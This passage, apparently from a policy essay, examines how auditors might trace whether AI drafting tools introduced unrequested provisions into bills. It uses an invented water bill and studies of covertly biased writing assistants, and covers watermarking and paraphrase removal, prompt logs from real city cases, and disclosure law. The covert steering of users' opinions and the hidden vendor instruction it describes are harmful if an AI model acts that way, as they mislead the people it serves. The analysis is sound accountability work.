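*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) extended this work in two experiments with 2,582 people. Dolan (2026) describes the design in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing, some with an assistant that favoured it. The opinions of those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than those of people who wrote alone. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the suggested text.

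In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Like the aide's note, this allows a before-and-after comparison, and the gap of weeks makes a commitment effect less likely. The opinions of people who wrote with AI assistance moved towards the side the assistant's suggestions favoured, while the control group's didn't move. About three-quarters of the people with AI assistance called the suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News.

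The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* quotes Naaman as saying "nothing helped".

Warnings can work in other settings. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. Knowing they were in an argument may have put them on guard. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* used a task with right answers, in which people judged whether an image had more dark or light cells. When the AI gave wrong advice, warned participants made almost as many errors as the others (32% versus 35%). In a later phase, they made fewer errors than the others on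 the same kind of image (15% versus 24%). Drafting a bill is closer to the writing experiments, because the aide isn't debating the tool and there is no single correct value for a threshold.

Both teams deliberately made their assistants one-sided, so their results show what such a tool can do rather than what an ordinary one usually does. But a vendor's hidden instruction to spare small operators is also one-sided, even if the vendor only meant to be helpful. Both teams also measured opinions soon after the writing task, and it isn't clear how long the changes last.

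### Asking the writer afterwards

An auditor should ask the aide whether they wanted the exemption, but these experiments give good reason to doubt the answer. An aide who says yes may be sincerely reporting an opinion they got from the draft. Asking whether the tool influenced them won't help much, because most participants whose opinions shifted said it hadn't.

Memory is another problem. Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Memory Gap*, had 184 people come up with short ideas and then write a sentence about each one, with or without a chatbot at each stage. About a week later, they asked where each idea had come from:

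| Source of the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Idea's source remembered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| The person | The person | 92.4% |
| The person | The person with AI | 64.0% |
| AI | The person with AI | 79.3% |
| AI | The person | 37.7% |

The lowest figure is for people who had put an idea from AI in their own words. They usually remembered the idea as their own. They were also slightly more confident when they were wrong, so their confidence didn't indicate accuracy.

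An aide who spends weeks on one bill may remember their work better than participants who produced 40 ideas in one session, but an audit may come months later. If the aide saw "50 megawatts" in the tool's output and wrote a new clause around it, their memory that they chose the number is weak evidence that they did.

The ratio used earlier for matching text also shows that a later answer is weak evidence of what an aide originally wanted. Suppose 95% of aides who had wanted a size exemption would defend it afterwards, and so would 70% of those who hadn't. The ratio for a defence is then 0.95 / 0.70, or about 1.4, which barely changes the odds. If 60% of those who wanted the exemption would have mentioned it in a note beforehand, compared with 2% of those who didn't, the ratio for finding it in the note is 30. These percentages are invented, but the gap between the two ratios would be large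 under most plausible assumptions.

Careful questioning can make people's accounts somewhat fairer. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance*, students who had to reflect while using ChatGPT showed half as much self-serving bias when they explained their successes and mistakes (0.21 versus 0.42 on the study's index). The auditor could ask the aide to explain the exemption before showing them the draft again. An aide who can't say why the limit is 50 rather than 10 probably didn't choose it, although people also forget good reasons.

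### When the writer comes to agree

A defender of AI drafting could accept all of this and say that there is nothing wrong with changing your mind. Good advisers often change legislators' minds. If the tool suggests that reporting would cost a small operator more than the information is worth, and the aide thinks about it and agrees, the exemption is now the aide's policy. It would be odd to count only people's first thoughts as their real preferences.

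It's true that a note made beforehand shows only where the writer started, and writers can change their minds. But the experiments suggest that better arguments can't fully explain the changes they found. The 2023 experiment assigned assistants at random, and people moved towards whichever side their assistant took. Each assistant may have made sound points, but participants' conclusions depended partly on which points they happened to see.

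In the standardised testing experiment, another group read the AI's arguments as a plain list before writing. Their opinions moved less than those of people who received similar arguments as suggestions while they typed. Writing with the assistant therefore had some effect beyond the content of its arguments. Williams-Ceci and colleagues can't say what caused it. People may have adjusted their opinions to fit what they had written, or one side's points may have come to mind more easily.

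Jakesch and colleagues also point out that their assistants affected people's writing from the first sentence, whereas persuasion by argument should build up gradually. This is weaker evidence, because suggestions could appear as soon as a writer paused in that first sentence, and one good point can change someone's mind quickly.

An auditor can test whether the writer's agreement is reflective by giving them the information and alternatives the draft left out. In the invented case, the aide should hear why a limit in megawatts is a poor guide to water use, and that the association's model bill contains the same exemption. The aide should also see a version of the bill with a limit of 10 megawatts and one with no exemption. If they still choose 50 megawatts and can explain why, the office has meaningfully endorsed the exemption. If they drop it, the earlier sign-off was little evidence that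 the office wanted it.

Endorsement after the fact doesn't change what put the exemption in the draft, so a fair finding would report both.

### What these studies can't show about professional drafters

Most participants in the main writing experiments were paid volunteers with little at stake. Jakesch and colleagues' participants spent an average of six minutes on the task and earned $1.50. Nobody was going to enforce what they wrote or challenge it in committee. Röttger and colleagues accept that people with more to lose may check AI text more carefully and edit it more. The 23% editing rate therefore doesn't estimate how often legislative staff change an AI draft.

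Opinion essays also differ from bills. Readers can rate how confident a paragraph sounds, but a bill's tone matters far less than its definitions and thresholds, which none of these four studies measured. A professional drafter might quickly spot a stray exemption, but an aide new to water policy might do worse than the volunteers, who already had opinions about social media.

Abdulhai and colleagues provide some evidence about experts at work by comparing about 18,000 peer reviews for a 2026 machine learning conference. Each paper in the comparison had one review by a person and one that the detector Pangram attributed to AI. The AI reviews gave slightly higher scores, averaging 4.43 compared with 4.13. The paper's abstract gives the difference as a full point, but it is 0.3. The AI reviews were also much more likely to discuss whether others could reproduce the work, and less likely to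 discuss how clearly the paper was written.

The reviewers had reason to be careful, because the conference banned AI-generated reviews and senior colleagues could see their names. AI evidently changed what the reviews covered despite the reviewers' expertise and the risk to their reputations. But reviewers who broke the rule may already have been less careful than the rest, and nobody knows what they would have written without AI.

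An office could measure more directly how often its own staff notice unrequested changes. With their agreement, a supervisor could plant some in practice drafts, such as a new exemption or a lower penalty, and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 90%, their sign-off on a real draft is decent evidence that they saw any change of this kind, but not if they catch only 30%. Ten planted changes would be too few to estimate the rate well, because three catches out of ten would fit a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

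## Keeping records that connect a draft to its sources

Auditors spend much of an audit reconstructing facts that someone could have saved during drafting, such as what the aide typed, which documents the search found and which model was running. A provenance record is a stored account of how people and software made a text, including the prompts, model version, source documents and edits.

Among the tools for tracing a draft's origins, only logs of prompts and retrieved documents bear directly on preferences, because they show who asked for what. A watermark can show that a particular AI system produced some of the words, signed content credentials can show a file's history, and a developer that stores past outputs can search them for a match.

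### Watermarks

A text carries a watermark only if the AI system's operator adds one. Researchers at Google DeepMind described one watermarking method, SynthID-Text, in *Nature*, in 2024, and Google has used it in Gemini. It changes how the software picks each token:

1. The model calculates the probability of every possible next token, as usual.
2. The software draws several candidates from those probabilities, sometimes the same one more than once.
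3. A function gives each candidate a score of 0 or 1. The score depends on a secret key and the previous four tokens.
4. The candidates compete in pairs. The higher score wins, and the software breaks ties at random.
5. The winners get new scores and compete again until one is left, which goes into the text.

Suppose the invented bill so far reads "Operators must", and the model gives "report" a probability of 50%, "disclose" 30% and "record" 20%. The software draws "report", "disclose", "report" and "record". In the first round, "disclose" and "record" score 1 and "report" scores 0, so each of them beats the "report" it is paired with. In the second round, "disclose" scores 1 and "record" scores 0, so the bill now reads "Operators must disclose".

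Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores for a finished text. Ordinary text averages about 0.5, because the scores are effectively random. In watermarked text the average is higher. For the first round it is:

average score = 0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − c)

Here c is the chance that two draws produce the same token. In the example, c is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, so the average is about 0.66. If one token had a probability of 98%, as the next word of a standard legal phrase might, c would be about 0.96 and the average only 0.51. Statutes contain many such phrases, which carry almost no watermark.

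Watermarks are also hard to detect in short passages. With one round of scoring, an unwatermarked ten-token sentence would contain seven or more 1s about 17% of the time. SynthID-Text gets more evidence from each token by using many rounds, but detection is still unreliable for a one-sentence exemption in conventional language.

Editing does further damage. Each score depends on the previous four tokens, so changing one token also scrambles the scores of the next four. Chang, Krishna and colleagues (2024), in *POSTMARK*, measured how well other watermarks survive when a second model paraphrases the text sentence by sentence. They set every test to wrongly flag 1% of unwatermarked text. The table gives results for two instruction-following models on two writing tasks:

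| Watermark | Texts caught before paraphrase | Texts caught after paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| KGW, which favours a "green list" of words that changes with the previous word | 86–100% | 16–24% |
| Unigram, which uses one fixed green list | 97–100% | 32–56% |
| EXP, which steers the sampling with a secret random sequence | 97–100% | 1–5% |
| PostMark, which adds chosen words afterwards | 96–100% | 46–69% |

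Paraphrased text was also harder to detect when the original was predictable. On one task, KGW detected 74.8% of paraphrased texts when the base version of Llama 3 8B had written them, and 21.6% when the more predictable instruction-following version had. These experiments are from 2024 and didn't include SynthID-Text or any legislation, so the percentages won't transfer to a bill. The general pattern probably will, because thorough rewording removes the word choices that carry the signal.

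The PostMark watermark might appeal to drafting vendors because they can apply it without access to the model's probabilities. It picks words related to the text's meaning from a secret table and has a model work them in. But in a statute, any added word could change somebody's duties. In the main tests, the number of added words was 12% of the text's length, which would mean 12 extra words in a 100-word provision. Chang and colleagues also found that the more robust watermarks all made texts less factually accurate.

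### Content credentials and searches of past outputs

Content credentials record the history of a file. Under the C2PA standard, which Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed, a program that saves a file can attach a statement of what it did. The program also calculates a fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the statement and fingerprint with a private key. Other people can check the signature with the matching public key. Each program that later edits the file can add its own signed entry.

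With a trusted timestamp, such an entry could prove that the invented exemption was in the file before the committee's lawyer opened it, so the lawyer didn't add it. But the credentials are attached to the file, so they are lost if the aide copies the text into the legislature's own template. A signature also proves only who made a statement about the file, not that the statement is true or complete. An entry that records only "edited" could mean that the aide fixed a comma or pasted in a lobbyist's clause.

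A developer that keeps its models' outputs can instead search them for the draft. The search can compare meaning as well as exact words, so it should work better on paraphrased text than most watermarks do. A 2023 study led by Kalpesh Krishna found that this kind of search still caught most paraphrased text.

Short passages are again the hardest to trace. If one in a million unrelated outputs contains something close to the exemption, a store of a billion outputs would hold about a thousand accidental matches. Even a true match could mislead, since the aide might have typed the exemption first and asked the model to check the grammar. An auditor can solve both problems by searching only the office's own account for the week of drafting and reading the messages around the match, but this amounts to reading a prompt log.

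### What released prompts have shown

In 2025, Bellingham, Washington, needed new utility billing software. KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to 'exclude' vendor from city contract* (2026) describes chat logs that KNKX and Cascade PBS obtained through a public-records request. The employee running the project asked ChatGPT for requirements that would "favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City", two likely bidders. Later the employee asked it to tailor another requirement to exclude Origin "without explicitly saying so".

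When asked, ChatGPT wrote a rule against software that relies on a third party's platform for its main functions, and the city included that rule word for word in its final list of requirements. At least 16 of the 350 requirements match ChatGPT's output exactly. VertexOne won with 275 points to Origin's 190, although its bid of about $2.5 million over five years was roughly $1 million higher.

The prompts were meant to disadvantage a vendor, and some of the wording they produced reached the official document. It is much less clear that the prompts determined who won the contract. Staff from several departments had watched demonstrations before the bidding opened, and the employee wrote that VertexOne was "by far everyone's strong preference". The KNKX report found no sign of a financial motive. The city began an independent investigation, and its mayor, Kim Lund, said there was more context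 than the messages showed.

The finished requirement looks like an ordinary technical preference. A suspicious competitor might have noticed who would benefit from it, but only the prompt shows its purpose. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud, told the reporters that such cases are usually exposed by whistleblowers because biased requirements tend to be highly technical.

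Something close to the invented bill happened in Kingsland, a Georgia city of about 20,000 people. Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the city manager, Lee Spell, gave ChatGPT a set of data-centre rules proposed in DeKalb County and asked for a Kingsland version. Before the council passed the resulting ordinance 3–0, one member praised it and admitted not knowing who had put it together.

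Spell later gave the reporter, Steven Hsieh, an export of 1,974 ChatGPT sessions. The sessions show that the DeKalb proposal was the template and that ChatGPT wrote or edited most of the ordinance, including its water and noise standards. The ordinance also let the city manager waive a requirement for closed-loop cooling, which reuses water, according to Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026). This power is awkward because the city manager submitted the text, but the clause alone doesn't show that Spell wanted it. An auditor could compare DeKalb's text, the chats and the final ordinance to check whether the clause came from the template, from ChatGPT or from a request by Spell.

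The ordinance allowed large data centres in "heavy industrial" zones, which Kingsland doesn't have. News4JAX's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) quotes a city notice that "more work needs to be done", partly on how the ordinance fitted the zoning rules. Downing (2026) reports in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* that the council eventually rescinded the ordinance.

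Another set of Kingsland chats reveals more about preferences. Spell was working on an ordinance about backflow (contaminated water running back into the public supply). ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full ordinance, then to add a resolution on fees, then to write a guide for staff. Raw Story reports that Spell answered "yes" each time and that the city adopted the package almost unchanged two weeks later. The water superintendent told Hsieh that a $25 annual fee in the package should have been a one-time charge. The published fee looks like a decision to charge people every year, but the log shows that the model suggested the fee resolution, and Spell's one-word reply is weak evidence that anyone considered how often residents should pay.

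Logs can also show a person rejecting a model's output. For *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work*, Sanford (2025) examined thousands of pages of logs, mostly from Bellingham and Everett. When ChatGPT reported that 29 public comments on Everett's development plan showed concern about rapid growth, a city employee replied that the comments seemed supportive of more housing. Another log contains a speech for Everett's mayor, Cassie Franklin, but a video of the event shows her giving a speech that was only vaguely similar. An auditor with only the log would have greatly overestimated how much of her speech came from ChatGPT.

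In other cases the model's text went out almost unchanged. Franklin sent a member of Congress a letter urging them to co-sponsor a bill on police drones, which ChatGPT had written from a three-sentence prompt. Franklin couldn't remember whether staff had mentioned that ChatGPT wrote the letter. None of the documents Sanford reviewed disclosed the use of AI, although Everett had told its staff to label such material.

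The best-known British case involves the ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. In January 2025, someone asked his department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), for a full export of it. In DSIT's *Response* (2025), officials refused because the account mixed personal and official chats and separating them would take more than 24 hours of work. They suggested asking for a plain-text copy of the official chats. *Tips on prompting ChatGPT for UK technology secretary Peter Kyle* (Willison, 2025) reports that New Scientist obtained records of Kyle's chats in what the magazine believed was the first test of whether freedom of information law covers them.

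DSIT's *Response* (2025) to the narrower request contains seven questions Kyle asked ChatGPT, with its answers. He asked which podcasts to appear on, what "digital inclusion" means and why small and medium-sized British businesses are slow to adopt AI. The last question bears on policy, and ChatGPT recommended government grants and subsidies, among other things. But the release has no dates or model version and does not show what Kyle did with the answers. It also lacks the metadata about his use of ChatGPT, which was in a separate file in the full export but not in the plain-text copy. The narrower wording made the request cheap enough to answer, but it also made the answer less useful to an auditor.

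### A minimum record for the invented bill

An office that wants its drafts to be traceable needs to keep seven things. For the invented bill, the record might look like this:

| What to keep | Entry | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Write a bill requiring large data centres to report their water use" | Did the aide ask for an exemption? |
| System prompt version | Vendor's version 14, which includes the line about small operators | Did the deployer ask for one? |
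| Model version and settings | The exact release and its sampling settings | Can an auditor repeat the run? |
| Documents retrieved | Two passages from the association's model bill and one from a state law | Which outside texts did the model receive? |
| Successive drafts | Five drafts, with the exemption in all of them | When did the exemption first appear? |
| Human edits | A colleague changed the reporting date, and nobody touched the exemption | Did a person add or alter it? |
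| Named approver | The office's legislative director | Who can say whether the office endorses it? |

This record rules out the colleague as the source, since the exemption was there from the first draft. It also shows that the aide never asked for an exemption, although the word "large" implied some kind of threshold. It doesn't show whether the vendor's line or the association's bill led to the exemption, because the model received both. The auditor still has to run the two-by-two test, but can now use the original inputs instead of guesses. If the exemption had first appeared in the fourth draft, right after a committee lawyer's edit, the auditor could skip the test and ask the lawyer about it.

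The record of the request should include the whole conversation, because a list of Spell's instructions alone would contain several replies of "yes" and leave out what ChatGPT had offered. The vendor has to keep the text of every system prompt version, or a reference to "version 14" will soon be meaningless. The office should store the retrieved passages themselves, since the vendor may update its library. The record should also include any dated note the aide wrote before drafting.

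Storage is hardly an obstacle, since twenty drafts of 10,000 words come to a little over a megabyte, less than many phone photographs. The main cost is sorting the material afterwards. DSIT refused a request for four other ministers' AI prompts on the grounds that there was a lot of material, with possibly exempt information scattered throughout it (*Response*, 2025). A tool that files each bill's record separately from the start would avoid most of that work.

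### Objections to keeping logs

Legislators need confidential advice, including on options they go on to reject, and a prompt log may contain all of it. Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments, and some refused on grounds of legal privilege. Confidentiality is a good reason not to publish every log, but a much weaker reason not to keep one. An independent auditor could read the record for a single disputed provision in confidence and publish only the finding. Offices can also redact logs, as the Washington cities did when they removed details of a police investigation and some sensitive computer code, and the rest was still informative. Somebody outside the office should check the redactions, though, because a single redacted line can hide the key evidence. For example, the Bellingham log would look far more innocent without the words "without explicitly saying so".

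Vendors may object that their system prompts are trade secrets, and a competitor could indeed copy a well-made prompt in seconds. A vendor could instead publish only a fingerprint of each version, calculated from the prompt plus a random string so that nobody can work out the text by guessing. In a dispute, the vendor would show the prompt and the string to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, and the auditor would check that they produce the published fingerprint. This would stop a vendor from quietly deleting the line about small operators before handing the prompt over. It wouldn't prove that the tool had run that prompt, so the auditor should still test whether the prompt reproduces earlier drafts.

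Personal accounts are harder to deal with. Lund told Sanford that her chats were missing from Bellingham's release because she hadn't been logged in, so ChatGPT hadn't saved them. *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence*, guidance from the UK's information regulator, the ICO, treats work prompts as recorded information if the tool keeps them, so there is nothing to request when it doesn't. The City of San Jose's *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* tell staff to create an account used only for city work. Such an account would have spared DSIT from separating Kyle's official chats from his personal ones, but the rule can't stop someone from using a private phone. A legislature could go further and ask for a record with every draft that an AI tool helped to write, then treat a draft without one as text of unknown origin that needs a full legal review.

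Even an official account can be incomplete. San José also has staff report their AI use on a form, which works only if they remember and are willing to do it. Atkinson and O'Bryan warn more generally that getting usage logs often requires insider access or a government's own reporting. A user can delete a ChatGPT conversation before exporting the rest, and an export of 1,974 sessions looks complete even if some are missing. Automatic logging by the deployer is safer than an export by the user, provided that the office can't edit the log and someone besides the vendor has a copy. The auditor can also compare the log with the bill. If the logged outputs and edits account for every provision except the exemption, a session, email or phone call is probably missing from the record, and the auditor can ask about that provision.

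The objection I'd expect officials to feel most strongly is that logging discourages honest drafting.

The Guardian recounts that Tony Blair, whose government passed the UK's Freedom of Information Act, later complained that it risked stopping frank discussion among ministers and officials. People write more frankly in chat logs than in most official papers. One Bellingham employee asked ChatGPT what to do about "having trouble convincing the local government that I work for to fund climate action". People who expect such questions to be published in a newspaper may stop asking them, or ask them somewhere that keeps no log.

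An office can reduce this risk by recording only drafting sessions, not early brainstorming, and by delaying any release until the legislature has voted. An aide could abuse this boundary by working out the exemption while "brainstorming" and then pasting it into a new drafting session. The record would at least show that the exemption was in the aide's request, so the aide would have to explain it.

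Officials may also write less candid prompts as they get used to having them logged. The Bellingham employee probably didn't expect reporters to read the prompts, and the next person who wants to exclude a vendor may avoid saying so in one. Future logs will probably still be good evidence of which documents and instructions a model received, but an innocent-looking request will be weaker evidence of what the writer wanted.

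## What the law requires authors and deployers to disclose

Disclosure rules require much less than the record an auditor would want for the invented bill. Most require only a public statement that someone used AI. Some also require the name of the tool, and a few require vendors to explain how they instructed the model, though usually to a government customer. Filings under lobbying laws can show who paid to influence a bill, but most of these laws predate chatbots and depend on contact between people.

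### Labels for AI text in the European Union

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act (*Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*) has required organisations that use AI to generate or manipulate certain text to disclose that they did so. The rule covers text published "with the purpose of informing the public on matters of public interest". An organisation is exempt if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

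The act calls any organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". For the invented bill, the aide's office would be the deployer. The vendor would be a "provider", because it offers the tool under its own name. Providers have to add machine-readable marks, such as watermarks, to their tools' output. A recent amendment, the AI Omnibus, gave providers of existing tools until December 2, 2026 to add the marks, but didn't postpone the office's duty to label text.

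It isn't clear that a bill needs a label. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, split the duty into three conditions. If the aide worked for a parliament in the EU, the bill would easily meet two of them. Anyone could read it on the parliament's website, and it concerns environmental protection, which the guidelines list as a matter of public interest. The third condition is that the text aims to inform the public, which the Commission takes to mean communicating knowledge, opinions or facts. A bill may not meet this condition, because it creates duties, while the Commission's examples are texts such as newspaper summaries, company reports and storm warnings. An explanatory note published with the bill is more likely to need a label. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

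The exemption for human review requires someone with relevant knowledge to examine the substance of the text and at least check the facts. Spell-checking or a quick approval isn't enough. The public should also be able to find out who is responsible for the text. The office also loses the exemption if AI makes substantive changes after sign-off, which could easily happen when someone asks a model to tidy up an approved bill.

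If Article 50 does cover bills, an aide who had only skimmed the invented draft would have to label it. The office wouldn't have to if a water lawyer had read every clause and found 50 megawatts reasonable, even if nobody there knew about the association's model bill. This exemption makes sense in a rule meant to keep unchecked AI text away from the public, but it makes the rule a poor way to trace preferences, because readers learn less about a carefully reviewed bill than about one that was only skimmed.

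Anyone can complain to the national authority that enforces the rule. Fines can reach €15 million, or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover if that is higher. EU institutions can be fined up to €750,000, and each country decides to what extent its own public bodies can be fined. A complaint could be more informative than a label, because the authority might ask the office to show how it reviewed the text, and the office's answer could include comments on the exemption.

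On June 10, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code that offers one way to prove compliance. Munch's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) explains that signatories promise to adopt policies for human review and ensure that someone holds editorial responsibility. Organisations that don't sign have to demonstrate compliance in other ways and may get more requests for information, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. The commitments Munch describes cover labels, detection and review, so an office could keep all of them without telling anyone which documents its drafting tool had used.

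### Notices in Texas and California

A Texas law on AI in government has been in force since January 1, 2026. The Washington Examiner's *AI is being implemented in government. How does that work legislatively?* describes it as requiring state agencies to disclose publicly how they integrate AI into their operations, but the act's disclosure clause only requires agencies to tell consumers when they are dealing with an AI system, such as a chatbot on a benefits website. A consumer who reads a regulation isn't dealing with the system that drafted it, so the clause would do little to help an auditor.

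California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942, passed in 2024) requires large AI companies to offer detection tools and embed hidden disclosures in what their systems produce. It covers images, video and audio but not text, so a bill drafted entirely by a chatbot would fall outside it. In September 2026, Miller (2026) reported in *California lawmakers send sweeping slate of AI bills to governor* that the legislature had approved more than 20 further AI bills, some of which require disclosure or review of AI use. Miller's summary mentions children, employees, health care and education, but not the drafting of laws.

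### Rules that name the tool

An auditor who wants to rerun a draft needs to know which model wrote it. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, an organisation of national parliaments, advises parliaments to label AI-assisted documents with the tool and its version. That would be much more useful than "AI-assisted" alone, but the advice is not binding. Suvanto and colleagues found no such labels in the British and Swedish texts.

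The British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard requires departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public or that interact with the public directly. A record describes what the tool is for, who supplied it and how it works. Each record covers a tool rather than a document, so a reader could learn that a department has a drafting assistant but not which consultation paper it helped to write.

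A 2022 law requires US federal agencies to publish similar lists of their current and planned uses of AI, according to *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen. Agencies reported about 3,600 uses for 2025, an increase of 70%, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Part of that increase came from fuller reporting by NASA, so it overstates the growth in actual use.

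The inventories exclude national security systems, the intelligence agencies, and AI used to carry out basic or applied research, under *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) from OMB, the White House budget office. The 2025 round introduced a separate category for widely used commercial tools, according to ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption*. Entries in that category can give very little detail. OSHRC, the agency that hears workplace safety disputes, lists common tasks in its *Consolidated AI Use Cases* (2025) and gives a yes or no for each, with a product name and a rough number of users. Its entry for image editing, for example, reads "Y", "Microsoft 365 apps" and "1-100".

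Some entries are more informative. Ascher (2026), in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, notes that the Treasury reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft regulatory documents. A company affected by a Treasury rule could reasonably ask whether that tool had helped write it, but couldn't find out from the entry. The aide in the invented case works for a legislature, which the inventory law doesn't cover.

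In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared purchasing contracts for the government, proposed requiring contractors to identify any AI system they use to perform a contract, according to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026). This could matter when an agency hires consultants to help with a rule. GSA issued a revised proposal in June with a narrower title about protecting data in language models (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026).

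### What vendors must tell the US government about system prompts

The rules that come closest to requiring deployers to disclose their hidden instructions are about political neutrality. Under President Trump's July 2025 executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's output unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents (Federal Register, 2025), so a vendor could disclose its evaluations and withhold the prompt.

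Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, turned the order into instructions for agencies. They have two tiers:

| Tier | What the agency asks the vendor for |
|---|---|
| Minimum, for every language model | An acceptable use policy, a summary of the model, system or data, user guides, and a way to report biased output |
| Enhanced, if the agency thinks it needs more | Information such as system prompts, results of bias tests, changes made by a company that resells the model, and features that show the sources of an output |

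If the invented vendor sold its tool to a federal agency, it could satisfy the minimum tier without disclosing the line about small operators. The enhanced tier could reveal the line, but Vought wants agencies to limit requests under that tier to matters directly relevant to neutrality and truthfulness. The vendor could argue that sparing small firms from paperwork has nothing to do with either.

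Vought accepts that an agency buying from a reseller may get only the information the original developer is willing to share, which is the same problem as with layered prompts. The memo also doesn't govern AI that a contractor chooses to use incidentally for administrative purposes. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026) makes more of this compulsory. Since May 2026, the department's contracts for AI systems have had to include a clause requiring contractors to describe, if the department asks, any system prompts that materially affect the model's behaviour. Contractors that build on someone else's model must also disclose their fine-tuning and other changes on request, and explain how these are likely to affect bias. The clause covers subcontractors,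 but not the contracts under which outside organisations run the department's laboratories. The answers go to the department, with no duty to publish them.

The same clause bars a system from systematically favouring any party, ideology or viewpoint by default. Most audits found a left lean, so quite a few products could violate the clause if it is read strictly. Lawfare points out that such a standard is hard to enforce because models' answers vary randomly.

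I doubt that neutrality tests would catch the invented exemption even if the department ran them perfectly. A typical test gives a model matching questions about the left and the right and compares the answers. A tool could treat Democrats and Republicans identically while adding an exemption for small operators to every bill it drafts.

### Who paid for the influence

Lobbying disclosure rules are much older than AI disclosure rules, and they are the only widespread rules that require disclosure of the interests behind a proposal. Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, lobbyists report each quarter who their clients are, how much money was involved, which issues and bills they worked on, and which chambers or agencies they contacted. They don't have to attach any text they proposed. The British register of consultant lobbyists is more limited. It lists the clients of firms that contact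 ministers or the most senior officials on their behalf, but not companies and associations that lobby for themselves.

An auditor could use such a register to identify groups that may have influenced a policy text. If the data-centre association had reported lobbying on water disclosure, its model bill would be an obvious document to compare with the draft, but the filing wouldn't show that the association supplied the exemption.

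AI drafting opens a gap in these laws because a lobbying contact triggers them. Under the US act, material that a group distributes to the public isn't a lobbying contact. If the association posts its model bill online and the vendor's search tool finds it, the association's sentence can reach the aide's draft without anyone lobbying the aide, and possibly without the association's knowledge.

The European Parliament comes closer to tracing the text itself. Since 2023, the member leading work on a piece of legislation has had to attach a list of the outside people and organisations that gave input on it. A member who received the association's bill by email would have to list the association, though not the sentence it contributed. It is much less clear that a group has given "input" when software finds its document in a search.

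Under one part of the EU's AI Act guidelines, AI agents that may interact with people must be designed to disclose that they are artificial and to identify the person they act for, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026). If the association sent an AI agent to negotiate the wording with the aide, the agent would have to disclose that it was artificial and acting for the association. The requirement does not apply to a document in a library.

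Two California bills deal with false or artificial participation. The state already bans lobbyists and lobbying firms from creating a false appearance of public support, and from sending officials messages in a real person's name without consent. CalMatters' *AB 1736* (2026) describes one of them, which would extend the ban to the companies and groups that employ lobbyists. This would close a loophole that lets clients run such campaigns themselves. The latest action listed there is a committee's 13–0 vote in favour on April 15, 2026.

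CalMatters' *SB 1159* (2026) describes a bill that would exclude AI systems from the terms "person" and "member of the public" in six state laws on public records, open meetings, lobbying, rulemaking and environmental review. The bill's latest recorded step is a referral to two Senate committees on March 4. It would stop an AI agent from claiming a right to comment in its own name, but it wouldn't stop a campaign from submitting AI-written comments under human names, which is what officials usually worry about.

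### Krell's proposed constitutional amendment

Maggy Krell, a Democratic member of the California Assembly, wants to go beyond disclosure. NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) reports that Krell planned to introduce an amendment to the state constitution on December 7 to prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. Legislators could still use AI to research, compare and summarise laws, but any law made in violation of the ban would be invalid. Two-thirds of both houses would have to approve the amendment before it went to voters.

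Krell didn't explain who would decide this or how. The law professor Ryan Calo told NPR that such a rule needs to be precise about "what it is that can't be used by whom".

The invented bill shows how hard it is to be precise. The aide asked for the bill, a legislator introduced it, and both houses would have to vote for it. If those decisions are enough to satisfy the amendment, no law passed in the normal way could violate it. If a court looked at each provision separately, the exemption would be a good candidate for a violation, since nobody in the office asked for it. But the court would need to know what the aide wanted beforehand and whether anyone considered the exemption before approving it, and a detector score couldn't establish either.

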